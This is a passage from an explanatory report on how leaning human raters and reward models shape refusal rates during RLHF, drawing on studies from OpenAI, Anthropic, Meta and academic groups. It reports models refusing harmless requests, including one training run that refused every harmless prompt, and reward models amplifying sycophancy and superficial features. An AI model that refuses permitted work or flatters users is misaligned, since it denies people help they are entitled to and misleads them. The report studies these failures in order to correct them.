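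Even a small lean has a visible effect. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk calculate the effect of the 3-point shift in their hypothesis about strained raters. A preference that moves from 50% to 53% changes the score gap by 0.12. At β = 5, this multiplies the odds of the favored response by 1.8, so a response that would have appeared 10% of the time appears 17% of the time.

A permissive lean follows the same equations, with refusing and complying swapped. Suppose refusing is better by 0.5 and raters overvalue compliance by 0.8. Then 57% of them prefer the harmful answer, and a model that started out complying 10% of the time ends up complying 33% of the time. Without safety training, though, many models answer most requests. If a model starts out complying 90% of the time, training on labels from raters without a lean lowers that to 42%, while labels from the permissive raters raise it to 98%.

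### Treating a lean as noise

A developer who mistakes a lean for noise can make things worse. One standard remedy for random flips is robust DPO, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* describes. It assumes a known flip rate ε and subtracts the expected contribution of the flipped labels from the training loss:

corrected loss = [(1 − ε) × loss with the label as given − ε × loss with the label reversed] / (1 − 2ε)

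In the borderline example with 20% random flips, this restores the original gap and brings refusals back to 0.9%. But suppose the labels contain a lean and no random flips, and the developer applies the same correction to the 57% who prefer the refusal. The correction raises the estimate of the true preference to (0.574 − 0.2) / 0.6, or 62%, and refusals rise from 33% to 58%.

Finding individual wrong labels is also hard on borderline requests. In *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026) consider someone who knows the true score gap d between two responses and must decide whether a single label comparing them has been reversed. If the label is equally likely beforehand to be reversed or not, the lowest achievable error rate is 1 / (1 + e^|d|). That is 5% for a gap of 3, but 38% for a gap of 0.5, which is not much better than guessing.

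Luo and colleagues' method gives every comparison a reliability weight, and reduces or reverses the weight of comparisons that the model strongly contradicts. When they used it to fine-tune a language model on data with 10% to 30% of the labels flipped, the model's quality did not fall as the flip rate grew, whereas models trained with ordinary DPO got steadily worse. The method would probably miss a lean on borderline requests, because the model has learned only small gaps between the responses there. The model therefore contradicts few labels strongly, and the method leaves mild contradictions at full weight. The method's theoretical guarantee also requires that an initial fit to the labels points in the right direction.

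### When refusals differ in quality

The odds formula gives every refusal of a request the same score. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove a more general result that does without this assumption. They apply it to sycophancy, but the theorem covers any behavior that an observer can score. Let g be 1 if a response refuses and 0 if it complies. The ideal solution then changes the refusal rate by

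Cov(g, e^(βr)) / Z

where the covariance is over the starting model's own responses and Z is the average of e^(βr). Training makes refusals more common exactly when they are overrepresented among the starting model's high-reward responses, with the very highest rewards counting most.

Under weak pressure, the change in the refusal rate is approximately β × Cov(g, r). Its direction depends only on what the paper calls the mean reward gap, so refusals increase if the average refusal scores higher than the average answer. Its size is also proportional to the starting refusal rate times the starting compliance rate, so if the starting model almost never refuses a certain request, a lean in the labels barely changes how often it refuses.

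Under strong optimization, rare high-scoring responses can reverse the direction of the shift. Suppose every refusal scores 1, while 99% of answers score 0 and the remaining 1% are excellent and score 3. The average answer scores only 0.03, so weak optimization favors refusing. At β = 1, refusals rise from 10% to 20%. At β = 3, training has shifted the model toward the excellent answers, and refusals fall to 2.6%. Refusals tend to resemble one another, while answers vary a lot in quality, so the rare high-scoring responses are probably more often answers. If so, the one-score formula overstates the effect of a cautious lean under strong optimization and understates the effect of a permissive one.

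To connect the reward gap to raters, Shapira and colleagues look only at mixed pairs, which here would mean one refusal against one answer. They convert raters' preference on each pair to log-odds and average the results. If the Bradley-Terry model fits the raters' preferences, this average equals the mean reward gap. A count of wins can point the other way, because a few lopsided losses can outweigh many narrow wins in the average. Suppose nine in ten refusals beat an answer 60% of the time, and the tenth is so preachy that it wins only 1% of the time. Refusals then win 54% of comparisons overall, but their average reward is slightly below that of the answers. If the raters' preferences don't fit the Bradley-Terry model, the average log-odds and the learned reward gap can have opposite signs, unless the lean is large compared with the fitting error.

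### Picking the best of several responses

A developer can also use a reward model without further training, by sampling N responses to a request and returning the one with the highest score. For this method, called best-of-N, Shapira and colleagues derive a similar formula:

change in refusal rate = N × Cov(g, U^(N−1))

Here U is a response's rank among the starting model's responses, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. Only the order of the scores matters, so a tiny advantage counts as much as a large one. In the borderline example with one score per group and b = 0.8, refusals score higher, so best-of-N returns a refusal whenever at least one of the N samples is a refusal. If the starting model refuses 10% of the time, best-of-N returns a refusal 34% of the time with four samples and 81% with sixteen. If b were 0.4, just below D, best-of-N would return a refusal only when every sample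 was a refusal, which with four samples happens once in 10,000 requests.

### Tests on sycophancy

Shapira and colleagues tested the mechanism on factual questions with a misleading hint. In some prompts, the user suggested a wrong answer but admitted being unsure. In others, the user challenged the model's first answer and asked whether it was sure. For each prompt, they generated 64 responses with instructions to support the user's view and 64 with instructions to correct it, then scored all 128 with public reward models trained on human comparisons.

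On roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts, the agreeing responses scored higher on average than the corrections. The share was similar across three reward models of about 0.4 billion to 7 billion parameters. The researchers then split the prompts by which kind of response scored higher and applied best-of-N to a different language model. A larger N made the selected responses more sycophantic on prompts where agreement had scored higher, and less sycophantic where correction had. That language model was also more sycophantic after PPO training than before.

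The split between prompts is the most informative result because it shows that a gap measured on one model's responses predicts how another model's behavior will shift. This is partly expected, since the same reward model measured the gap and chose the responses. The agreeing and correcting responses also came from different instructions, so the reward models' scores may partly reflect an encouraging tone. The researchers did not measure any rater's lean, so only the theorem supports the link from raters to reward.

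The theorem also applies to refusals because it holds whichever behavior g records. But we can't infer from the experimental figures how often reward models favor refusing a harmless request. Whether a request is harmless also depends on a written policy, unlike the right answer to a trivia question.

### The smallest correction

The same theory gives a way to stop the amplification. Among all policies that are no more sycophantic than the starting model, Shapira and colleagues find the one closest to what ordinary RLHF would have produced. A developer can reach it by subtracting a penalty λ from the reward of every response that shows the unwanted behavior. The smallest sufficient penalty is

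λ = max{0, (1/β) ln(m₁ / m₀)}

where m₁ is the average of e^(βr) over responses with the behavior and m₀ is the average over the others. If training would not have increased the behavior anyway, the penalty is zero. Since a separate penalty for every prompt would be expensive and might generalize badly, they also describe a single penalty for all relevant prompts. They did not test the correction themselves, but they cite earlier work by Papadatos and Freedman (2024), who reduced sycophancy under best-of-N by subtracting an agreement signal from the reward.

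For the borderline request with b = 0.8, the formula gives a penalty of λ = b − D = 0.3, which holds refusals at their starting rate of 10%. Raters without a lean would have brought refusals down to 0.9%, and matching that would take a penalty of 0.8, equal to the whole lean. The correction therefore stops training from making the habit worse but doesn't produce the drop in refusals that labels without the lean would have.

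The penalty also has to be limited to the right prompts. For sycophancy, it covers only prompts in which the user is wrong. For over-refusal, it would cover only requests that the model should answer, but identifying those requires the same judgment that the raters got wrong. Penalizing all refusals would push the model toward answering harmful requests as well.

### Small doses of biased data

Zhang and colleagues found that a reward model can learn a preference from a very small part of its training data, so a lean may not have to run through the whole dataset to affect the model. They started with 71,600 preference pairs and removed every example that contained bold text or lists. They then added back a few pairs in which the two responses were identical except that the preferred one used bold text or a list. Finally, they measured how often the reward model scored the formatted version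 of a response above the same response without formatting.

With no added pairs, the reward model favored lists 51% of the time. Adding about 100 list pairs, 0.14% of the data, raised this to 71.5%, and raising their share to 0.7% brought it to 77.5%. For bold text, adding 0.7% of such pairs raised the model's preference from 57.5% to 88%.

The few added pairs had such a large effect partly because the researchers had removed the other examples with these formats, leaving the reward model no other direct evidence about them. Refusals, like these formats, are easy to recognize, so a few hundred labels that lean one way might have a similar effect if the dataset had few other comparisons between refusals and answers to safe requests. The same labels would probably matter much less among thousands of such comparisons.

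The bias then grew in training. When Zhang and colleagues used their reward models to train a language model with DPO, the language model produced more bold text and lists than before, even when the reward model had been trained without the added pairs. Given the same number of queries to the reward model, PPO and a version of DPO that repeatedly generates fresh responses both amplified the formats more than DPO on a fixed set of responses did. After one round on 20,000 prompts, repeated DPO had produced about as much bias as the fixed version had after 60,000, and later rounds added more. As the language model changes, it writes more responses in the favored format, and the reward model keeps rewarding them.

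### Features that raters barely favor

Reward models can also rely on a feature much more than people do. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, studied length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. They had a language model rewrite responses to exaggerate one feature at a time while keeping the rest similar, then compared which versions people and reward models preferred. Across the five features, having more of the feature correlated slightly negatively with human preference (−0.12 on average) but positively with a strong reward model's preference (+0.36). The reward models and AI judges they tested disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of cases.

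The researchers then looked for the source in 2,500 examples of the reward models' training data. When only one of two responses used list formatting, people preferred the one with the list 65.5% of the time. When only one used jargon, they preferred it just 54.4% of the time, yet on the rewritten pairs the reward models disagreed with people about jargon more than half the time.

Part of this exaggeration may come from using scores to choose between responses. A reward model that learned the 54.4% preference perfectly would give jargon an advantage of just 0.18 points. But if two responses are otherwise equal, the one with jargon would score higher every time, even though only a slight majority of raters prefer it. The same would happen with the 57% preference for refusing the borderline request. This can't be the whole explanation, because people disliked some of the features that the reward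 models favored. The people who judged the rewritten pairs also hadn't labeled the training data, so some of the disagreement may be between two groups of people.

### Preferences without reasons

Even when raters have no lean, a reward model can learn from their comparisons to favor refusals, because a comparison records which response was better but not why. Hahm and colleagues showed this by training a model to link an irrelevant habit with quality. When a prompt contained the phrase "can you", the model wrote either a good response that mentioned "AI" or a worse one that did not. GPT-4.1 then ranked the responses for helpfulness and harmlessness.

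When two responses had similar content, GPT-4.1 chose the one without the keyword "AI" 79.4% of the time. But responses with the keyword were better written, so 41% of the resulting preference pairs had it only in the preferred response, and 0.12% had it only in the rejected one. Human raters produced a similar imbalance, 36% against 1.3%. The reward model learned to favor the keyword itself, scoring the version with it higher in 76.9% of new pairs with similar content. Training with PPO or DPO raised the share of responses with the keyword from 19% to 100%, and best-of-16 sampling raised it from 20% to 60%.

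Refusals could benefit in the same way. Suppose a model declines politely and fluently but writes clumsy, evasive answers to sensitive medical questions. Raters could correctly prefer many of the refusals, and the reward model might then score responses higher just for refusing and rank a refusal above even a good answer. Then b would be positive in the reward model although it was zero in the raters, and auditing the raters would not reveal the problem. Comparing good answers with good refusals should help, since in the keyword experiment the amplification disappeared once responses with and without "AI" were about equally good.

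## What happens when the raters lean cautious?

Several developers have trained models on human safety ratings and ended up with models that refuse too much, but cautious raters may not have been the cause. In the best documented cases, the raters mostly followed their instructions, and much of the over-refusal came from what those instructions rewarded and which responses the raters saw.

### Human ratings and written rules

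The most detailed case comes from OpenAI. In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) trained three versions of a model comparable in size to GPT-4. All three learned from helpfulness ratings on conversations that contained no unsafe requests, and the helpful-only version learned from nothing else. The human-data version also learned from human ratings of responses to about 5,900 safety-related prompts. The rule-based version was trained without those safety ratings, using instead a score that a language model calculated from written rules.

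OpenAI's written policy for the experiment required the model to answer some sensitive requests, such as classifying a hateful text, and to refuse others, such as writing malware, with only a brief apology. If users talked about harming themselves, the model had to respond with empathy but decline to describe methods.

The raters knew this policy and had spent several months labeling similar prompts under similar instructions. For each prompt, a rater sampled four responses from a model and scored them from 1 to 7. When the policy called for a refusal, a perfect refusal earned a 7, a long-winded one earned less and a response with forbidden content earned a 1. Raters were instructed to give a wide spread of scores and could resample responses to get one. They also supplied an ideal response to each prompt, which the model learned to imitate before reinforcement learning. The safety ratings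 made up about 1% of the reward model's training data.

For the rule-based version, the researchers broke the policy into 21 yes-or-no statements about a response, such as whether it contains an apology, criticizes the user or complies with the request. A grader, itself a language model, estimated the probability that each statement was true. The reward was then

total reward = helpfulness reward + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + …

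where each φ is one of the grader's probabilities and each w is a weight. To set the weights, the researchers had a model write four responses of known quality to each prompt. For a malware request, these were a perfect refusal, two flawed refusals and a response with the malware. They then adjusted the weights so that, as far as possible, each better response outscored each worse one by at least one point. The rules therefore act directly on the gap between the scores for refusing and complying. The method needed only 518 human-labeled responses, which the researchers used to refine the grader's instructions.

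Members of the research team then compared the three versions without knowing which was which. They used 198 safe prompts from XSTest and a sample of prompts that a moderation filter had flagged as unsafe in WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations. The researchers judged that the model should answer 283 of the prompts and refuse 70.

| Version | Responses free of disallowed content | Requests answered, of those it should answer |
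|---|---|---|
| Helpful-only | 93.6% | 98.1% |
| Human safety data | 100% | 84.7% |
| Rule-based | 97.3% | 97.0% |

The human-data version refused 15.3% of the requests it should have answered, compared with 1.9% for the helpful-only version. In one of the paper's examples, it refused to explain the perfect strategy for stealing a base in baseball.

The safety scores make the helpful-only version look safer than it was. Their margins of error fit a sample of about 350 responses, so they seem to cover all the prompts, most of which were harmless. On 790 unsafe prompts from WildChat, the helpful-only version produced disallowed content 14% to 31% of the time, depending on which automated checker judged it. The rule-based version did so 4% to 5% of the time, and the human-data version about 1% or less. The rule-based version avoided most of the over-refusal but produced more harmful content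 than the human-data version.

Most of the requests that the human-data version wrongly refused were probably borderline ones from real users. In a separate test on the 198 XSTest prompts alone, it refused 4.5%, or about nine. If it refused as few of them in the human evaluation, its other 34 or so wrongful refusals were among the 85 flagged WildChat prompts that deserved an answer, a refusal rate of about 40%.

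### The run that refused everything

Those results come from the researchers' second attempt to train on the human ratings. The first attempt produced a model that refused every harmless request in the test set and so got a perfect safety score.

Mu and colleagues traced the failure to the responses the raters had sampled. Prompts that called for a refusal came with highly scored refusals, as they should. But only a third of the prompts that called for an answer came with a low-scored refusal. The dataset had equal numbers of both kinds of prompt, so refusals marked as good outnumbered refusals marked as bad by three to one. The instructions asked for diverse responses but didn't specify how many harmless prompts should include a refusal, so a rater could comply by sampling four answers of varying quality.

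The resulting reward model scored refusals of harmless requests almost as highly as helpful answers. In the ideal solution of RLHF, equal scores would have left the refusal rate unchanged. But that solution treats each request separately, while in a real model, training on one request affects responses to others. If refusing earns a high reward on harmful requests and only slightly less than helping on harmless ones, a model can score well by always refusing. This plausibly explains what happened here, though the researchers say only that the near-equal scores made the reward easier to exploit.

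To repair the data, they replaced one less-than-ideal response to each harmless prompt with a refusal from a handwritten list of about 50. They left the raters' judgments unchanged and retrained the model, which produced the human-data version in the table.

### Judgment, instructions or sampling?

The failed run is better evidence of a gap in what the data covered than of a lean among the raters, since every label could have been correct.

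The remaining 15% is harder to attribute. Results for a smaller model suggest that much of the problem arose in reinforcement learning. After imitating the raters' ideal responses, it refused 11.3% of harmless requests. Reinforcement learning with the human-data reward model raised that to 24.7%, while in the rule-based version, reinforcement learning lowered the rate from 10.0% to 6.3%. This is what the theory predicts if the human-data reward model favored refusals on some harmless requests, but we can't tell whether that came from the raters' judgments or a lingering shortage of examples. A shortage can increase over-refusals, which rose to 28.5% when the researchers cut the human data to 518 responses. They suspect the reward model had too few examples to learn which requests to refuse.

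The raters may also have leaned slightly toward caution. They decided which kind of response each training prompt called for, and an automated system made the same decision for the rule-based version. The raters marked 3,192 of the 5,871 prompts for some form of refusal, while the system marked 3,016. The paper has no gold labels to show which was right.

The researchers also added the rules to two reward models that they describe as prone to over-refusal. With the human-data reward model, the rules cut over-refusals by 16 percentage points, from 24.7% to 8.3%, while the share of safe responses fell from 99.3% to 96.2%. The paper also reports a 10% reduction with a reward model trained on outdated safety data, but its detailed results don't seem to support that figure. If we read them in the way that fits the 16-point reduction, safety rose by about 10 points and over-refusals fell only from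 3.2% to 2.1%. The 16-point result is still useful because the researchers fitted the rules on top of an existing reward model, so they could offset its preference for refusals without knowing the cause.

Raters' own habits did clearly affect the labels in another of the team's experiments. When ranking responses to messages about self-harm, some raters favored those that gave the number of a US suicide hotline, which would not have helped users in other countries. Mu and colleagues cite this as an example of raters falling back on their own assumptions when instructions leave something out. These raters were not leaning toward refusal, but the same could happen if the instructions don't explain how to handle a borderline request.

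An experiment with graders of different sizes comes closest to varying a rater's errors while holding the rest of training fixed. The researchers counted how often each grader's rules gave a worse response a higher reward than the ideal one.

| Grader size | Errors on prompts to answer | Errors on prompts to refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Extra small | 32.7% | 5.2% |
| Small | 17.3% | 0.9% |
| Medium | 5.4% | 0.6% |
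| Large | 1.5% | 0.3% |

The smaller graders made most of their errors on harmless prompts, and the models trained with them refused more harmless requests. Safety was about the same for every grader size. So the graders' one-sided errors carried over into the trained models, as the theory predicts. But the test doesn't isolate the effect of a cautious lean, because the small graders were also much less accurate in general. The smallest judged 44% of the individual statements correctly, compared with 94% for the largest. Some of the wrongly ranked responses may also have been poor answers rather than refusals.

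### Evasive answers at Anthropic

Anthropic had a similar problem two years earlier. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), it collected two sets of comparisons. For the helpfulness set, raters asked a model for help and chose the better of two replies. For the harmlessness set, they tried to provoke the model and chose the more harmful reply, and training then favored the other one. Anthropic mostly let the raters decide what "harmful" meant. When its researchers judged about 320 comparisons from both sets, they agreed with the raters only 63% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

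Early models trained on these data overreacted to anything remotely sensitive. They recommended therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues thought that a reply like "I can't answer that" was probably enough to score very well for harmlessness, and was much easier to learn than being helpful. During training, the model's harmlessness scores reached the top of the range seen in the data, while its helpfulness scores stayed in the middle. The penalty for departing from the starting model was only 0.001 (β = 1,000), so it did little to prevent this.

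The rating format made the problem worse. Each conversation continued from the reply that the rater had chosen, so harmful conversations became more harmful. After the first turn, the data contained few examples of a thoughtful response to a harmful request. The researchers wanted the model to act like a "hostage negotiator" that explains why a request is harmful and perhaps talks the user out of it. The model instead learned from the comparisons what to avoid. In early versions of the experiment, having to provoke harmful behavior while picking the least harmful reply also confused some raters and led to labeling errors.

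Anthropic partly fixed the problem by using a larger share of helpfulness prompts in reinforcement learning. By adjusting the balance between helpfulness and harmlessness, the researchers could produce models that avoided sensitive topics almost entirely or models that nearly always engaged with them. We can therefore infer little about raters from a model's over-refusal unless we also know how much weight the developer gave the raters' harmlessness judgments.

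Later that year, in *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) blamed the ratings more directly. They wrote that the earlier assistant was evasive because raters had rewarded evasive responses to harmful requests. Once a user had made an objectionable request, the assistant could stay evasive for the rest of the conversation.

The researchers traced the raters' preference for evasive replies to the instructions. Anthropic had simply asked which reply was more harmless, which they thought had produced a lot of data favoring evasion. They added that asking for the more harmful reply may also have contributed. For the new paper's tests, they told raters that if two replies were equally harmless, they should prefer the one that explained its objections. Under these instructions, the older model's harmlessness ratings fell in the later stages of training, probably because it was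 becoming more evasive. Its lead in harmlessness over a helpful-only model was also much smaller than in the earlier paper.

New instructions seem to have reversed the raters' verdict on evasive replies. But Anthropic had also moved its testing from workers on Upwork and Mechanical Turk to workers from Surge AI, who may have had different preferences, so the change in workers may also explain the reversal.

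Whether the original raters leaned cautious depends on the standard used to judge them. Their instructions made it correct to prefer "I can't answer that" to a mildly harmful reply, but preferring it to an equally harmless explanation was a mistake under the standard Anthropic adopted later. For its new model, Anthropic kept human ratings of helpfulness but used AI feedback for harmlessness.

### What the harmlessness data contain

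Anthropic released its comparisons to the public, and developers have used them to train more than 200 models. Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, read 4,200 of the replies that raters had preferred in the harmlessness set. They sorted the replies into three groups:

- 11.8% were acceptable, because the model refused for safety reasons or explained the problem.
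- 44.5% were harmless only because the model had failed to do the task. It wrote nonsense, misunderstood the request or repeated it.
- 43.7% were harmful, and raters had chosen them only because the alternative was worse.

Only one person labeled each reply, so the exact shares are uncertain, but they suggest that raters seldom had a good refusal to choose. Picking a garbled reply over a racist one is sensible, but a model can learn from that choice that garbled replies are good.

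The researchers then trained three small models with DPO. They picked older models without extensive safety training, so that any caution would come from these data.

| Model | Training data | Refused safe prompts | Refused unsafe prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | Helpfulness only | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| GPT-2 Large | Full | 33.7% | 61.2% |
| Pythia 2.8B | Helpfulness only | 0.1% | 1.4% |
| Pythia 2.8B | Full | 16.0% | 44.2% |
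| OPT 2.7B | Helpfulness only | 0.1% | 1.0% |
| OPT 2.7B | Full | 26.0% | 62.5% |

The models trained on the full data are neutral to somewhat permissive, with signal detection criteria between 0.07 and 0.57, although they look cautious if we count only their refusals of safe prompts. They learned to refuse, but their sensitivity is low (d′ between 0.7 and 1.0), meaning they don't distinguish very well between requests they should refuse and requests they should answer.

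Some of these refusals may also have been apologies for not understanding, because Chehbouni and colleagues detected refusals by searching for phrases such as "I'm sorry". The word "sorry" appeared in 20% of the GPT-2 model's outputs after training on the full data, compared with 0.1% after training on helpfulness alone. The researchers think the model was probably imitating the failed replies that raters had preferred.

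Refusal rates for safe prompts varied with the group mentioned. The GPT-2 model refused 92% of safe prompts that mentioned African Americans and 88% of those that mentioned Hispanic people, but only 30% of those with the word "young" and 20% with "older". Words such as "Muslim" and "Jewish" were more common in the harmlessness set, while "young" and "old" were more common in the helpfulness set. The researchers removed every example whose prompt contained one of 50 identity terms and retrained the models. Refusals of safe prompts fell from 34% to 23% for GPT-2 and from 26% to 21% for OPT, but rose slightly for Pythia, from 16% to 17%. The subjects people raised when provoking the model therefore seem to explain part of the over-refusal, regardless of how raters judged the replies.

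*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports a very different figure for harmful replies in Anthropic's data. It used GPT-4o-mini to screen 49,388 pairs and found that only 6.6% of the preferred replies were unsafe. The AI judge may have been more lenient than the human readers, and the mix of pairs was probably different. One of the paper's examples is a refusal that a rater marked as worse because it was less helpful, which suggests that the sample included helpfulness comparisons. GPT-4o-mini also classified 87.2% of the rejected replies as safe. Only 8% of the pairs had a safe preferred reply and an unsafe rejected one, so most of these comparisons could teach a model little about how to tell safe replies from harmful ones.

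### More safety data, more refusals

In *Llama 2* (2023), Meta tested the effect of adding more safety data of the same kind. It trained six versions of a model on the same roughly 900,000 helpfulness examples and gave each a different share of about 100,000 safety examples, from none to all. The versions with more safety data handled risky prompts much better but also refused more harmless ones.

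On ordinary prompts, the over-refusal rate was only about 0.05% even with all the safety data. It was much higher on 210 borderline prompts that Meta had written to look dangerous, such as a request for a recipe for "Christmas Crack", a kind of candy. The average helpfulness score stayed about the same throughout, so it didn't reveal the problem. The researchers noticed the extra caution by talking to the model and then built a test for it.

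Outside researchers later found a more extreme result for one of the released models. *Surgical, Cheap, and Flexible* (2024) reports that the 13-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2 answered only 5.5% of OR-Bench's hard prompts, and suggests heavy safety training as the cause. That figure is a poor guide to everyday use, though, because of how OR-Bench's creators chose those prompts.

Meta's experiment varied the amount of safety data and not the raters, so a coverage gap could explain its result without any lean.

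*Refuse without Refusal* (2026) found a similar pattern in a newer model, Llama 3.1 8B, and showed that the wording of the refusals matters. The researchers fine-tuned the model on between 256 and 2,048 safety examples. When the examples contained only statements of refusal, the share of harmless look-alike prompts that the model answered fell from 46% to 18% as the number of examples grew. The extra examples made the model almost no safer, since it already complied with at most 3% of harmful prompts after 256 examples. When the examples gave the reason for declining without a statement of refusal, the model still answered 67% of the look-alikes after 1,024 examples, compared with 25% when they contained only statements of refusal. In both cases, it complied with at most 3% of the harmful prompts.

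No rater compared responses in this experiment, so it cannot show how a rater's lean affects refusals. It does suggest that Anthropic's later instructions, which favored explanations over evasion, could have both reduced refusals of harmless requests and improved replies to harmful ones.

### Changes in practice

Developers have since begun to train against over-refusal. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how Meta collected borderline prompts that resembled its adversarial ones and trained the model to answer them helpfully. Meta compared different mixtures of safety and helpfulness data by measuring both false refusals and policy violations. It also wrote a guideline for the tone of refusals and checked new safety data against it.

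Developers audit the instructions as well as the raters. Mu and colleagues describe weekly reviews of a sample of labels to find gaps in the guidance. During their own data collection, they had to explain several times what they meant by "diverse" responses. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends guidelines tied to a specific policy and labels for individual rules when helpfulness and harmlessness conflict. If raters' standards drift, it recommends calibration tasks and periodic audits.

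Written rules are also quicker to correct than human ratings. A developer who finds a mistake in a grader's instructions can fix it and apply the new version to all the data. If the mistake is in the instructions to human raters, the developer may have to throw out labels and collect new ones, and may not discover the problem until after training, as happened in OpenAI's failed run. But rules work best when a policy can be split into statements that are easy to check. They also move the judgment from people to a grader model, which Mu and colleagues warn could magnify the grader's biases.

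## What happens when the raters lean permissive?

Permissive raters would presumably teach a model to answer requests it should refuse, but the evidence is mostly indirect. It comes from an early OpenAI model whose raters were told to put helpfulness first, an experiment on toxic language, and what users say and do when a chatbot refuses a request.

### Helpfulness first

InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, was a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained with RLHF to follow instructions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI hired about 40 contractors as raters after screening them for how well they recognized sensitive content. When producing training data, the raters had to prioritize helpfulness to the user over truthfulness or harmlessness. For the final evaluation, raters instead had to favor the more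 truthful and harmless response in most cases, unless another was much more helpful, only slightly less truthful or harmless, and not about a high-stakes subject such as medicine or law.

OpenAI chose raters who were good at spotting harm, then told them to give it less weight when labeling the training data. Even if every rater followed these instructions perfectly, the labels leaned permissive by the standard of the final evaluation.

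The researchers did this because whether a text is harmful depends on its use, and raters couldn't see what customers would do with a response. A customer might, for example, want toxic text to train a toxicity filter. OpenAI had at first asked raters whether each output was potentially harmful, but dropped the question because it required too much speculation.

To test InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues had it continue sentences, many of them rude or violent. When told to be respectful, it produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3, but without that instruction it produced about as many. When the researchers explicitly asked for toxic text, InstructGPT's output was much more toxic than GPT-3's. They wrote that perhaps the model's greatest limitation was that it usually did what users asked, even when that could cause harm.

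InstructGPT's extra toxicity on request is what we would expect from labels that reward helpfulness above all, but comparing it with GPT-3 doesn't isolate the effect of the labels. GPT-3 was bad at following instructions, so some of the extra toxicity came from InstructGPT following them better. OpenAI didn't train a second version on labels that put harmlessness first. Only about 7% of the reward model's training prompts involved sensitive content, so it may also have seen too few of them.

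InstructGPT also hedged a lot, and this habit has a clearer link to the raters' instructions. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin, it replied that there was no way to predict this accurately. The researchers suspected that it hedged so much partly because they had told raters to reward humility.

They were already considering refusals as a remedy for harmful answers, and warned that a model might overgeneralize and refuse harmless requests. This later happened in OpenAI's first attempt to train on human safety ratings, described in the previous section.

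### Women's ratings and men's ratings

A proper test of a permissive lean would be to train the same model separately on ratings from two pools of raters that differ only in their lean. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) came closest in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, though they studied toxicity rather than refusals.

The researchers recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Each person rated five responses, drawn at random from a pool of 1,761, on five qualities that included toxicity and emotional awareness, for a total of 27,375 ratings. All the prompts concerned gender. An uncensored model wrote the responses, sometimes with instructions to answer as an empathetic person or as someone who believes in patriarchy.

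Men rated the responses 18% less toxic than women did. This figure comes from a regression for ordered categories, so it probably describes the odds of giving a higher toxicity rating rather than the average score. Politics and ethnicity had no significant effect on toxicity ratings. Men were also more permissive than women in the DIVE and PluriHarms data.

The researchers then used DPO to fine-tune one copy of a model on women's toxicity ratings and another on an equal number of men's. They repeated this with seven models of 1 to 14 billion parameters, and GPT-4o-mini scored the outputs for toxicity. On average, the copies trained on men's ratings scored 0.035 higher, on a scale that seems to run from 0 to 1.

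Noise is an unlikely explanation, because men here agreed with one another as much as women did. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that is 1 when raters always agree and 0 when they agree only by chance, was 0.38 for both groups. In the PluriHarms data, by contrast, permissive raters were also less consistent.

Two other comparisons came out the same way. Conservatives gave the responses higher marks for emotional awareness than liberals did, by about 27%, and Black participants gave higher marks than White participants, by 44%. GPT-4o-mini then scored the models trained on the more generous group's ratings lower on emotional awareness, by 0.049 in the political comparison and 0.046 in the ethnic one.

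The cause is unclear, because general leniency, like general harshness, should cancel out when a model learns from comparisons. Either men ranked the responses differently from women, for example by minding certain kinds of insult less, or the ratings were converted into pairs using a fixed cut-off, so that a lenient rating could move a response from the rejected side to the preferred one.

The gap between the men's and women's versions is also small. Fine-tuning on everyone's ratings lowered toxicity by 0.242 compared with the original models, which is about seven times that gap. Men and women might also be especially likely to differ about gender, so their ratings on other subjects, such as requests for malware, could be closer together.

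Ali and colleagues report that GPT-4o-mini, which scored the models, agreed with human experts 85% of the time. But if its toxicity scores were closer to women's ratings than to men's, the scoring would still favor the models trained on women's ratings. The study also had no gold labels, so we can't tell whether the men were too permissive or the women too cautious.

The biggest limitation of this experiment for this report is that it concerns toxicity rather than refusal. Participants read a definition of toxicity as rude, disrespectful or threatening language. A model can avoid such language without refusing more often, and it can politely give instructions for something dangerous.

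### Scales and votes

How the researchers recorded and combined the ratings mattered more than whether men or women had given them.

| Toxicity ratings used for training | Reduction in toxicity |
|---|---|
| All ratings, five-point scale | 0.242 |
| All ratings, three-point scale | 0.225 |
| All ratings except neutral ones, two-point scale | 0.198 |
| Average rating for each response | 0.229 |
| Majority vote | 0.158 |
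| First rater only | 0.146 |
| Only responses with unanimous ratings | 0.039 |

Keeping all the ratings reduced toxicity by 0.084 more than majority voting did, over twice the gap between men's and women's versions. Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement contains information about safety that majority voting discards. Majority voting had a similar effect in DICES.

But the methods also differ in how much data they leave for training. Each response had about three raters, and they disagreed on roughly 85% of responses, so training only on unanimous ones discarded most of the dataset. With less data, a model may stay closer to its behavior before this training, which would look the same as a permissive lean in these results.

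Averaging the ratings leaves one label per response, just as majority voting does, but it did almost as well as keeping all the labels. So having fewer labels can't easily explain all of majority voting's shortfall, unless many responses had no majority and were dropped. That could happen fairly often with three raters and five options.

### Users who want an answer

Developers also learn from their users' feedback. Unlike contractors, users wrote the request themselves and usually want the answer, so they have a reason to rate a refusal poorly even when a written policy calls for it.

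Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, tested how much a user's motive matters. They gave 480 people harmless-looking questions to ask a chatbot, together with a reason for asking. A request for classic jokes, for example, came either from a humorist compiling a coffee-table book or from someone who wanted jokes to turn against certain groups. The chatbot then gave one of five prepared responses:

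- a full answer
- partial compliance, meaning general information without usable details or any open refusal
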